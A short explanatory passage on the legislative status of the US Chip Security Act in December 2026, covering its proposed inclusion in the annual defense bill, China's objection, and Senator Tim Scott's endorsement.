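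The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to include it and two other export-control bills in the annual defense bill, and China's government objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress passes the defense bill every year, so the act is likely to become law, but negotiators had not released the final text by December 4.
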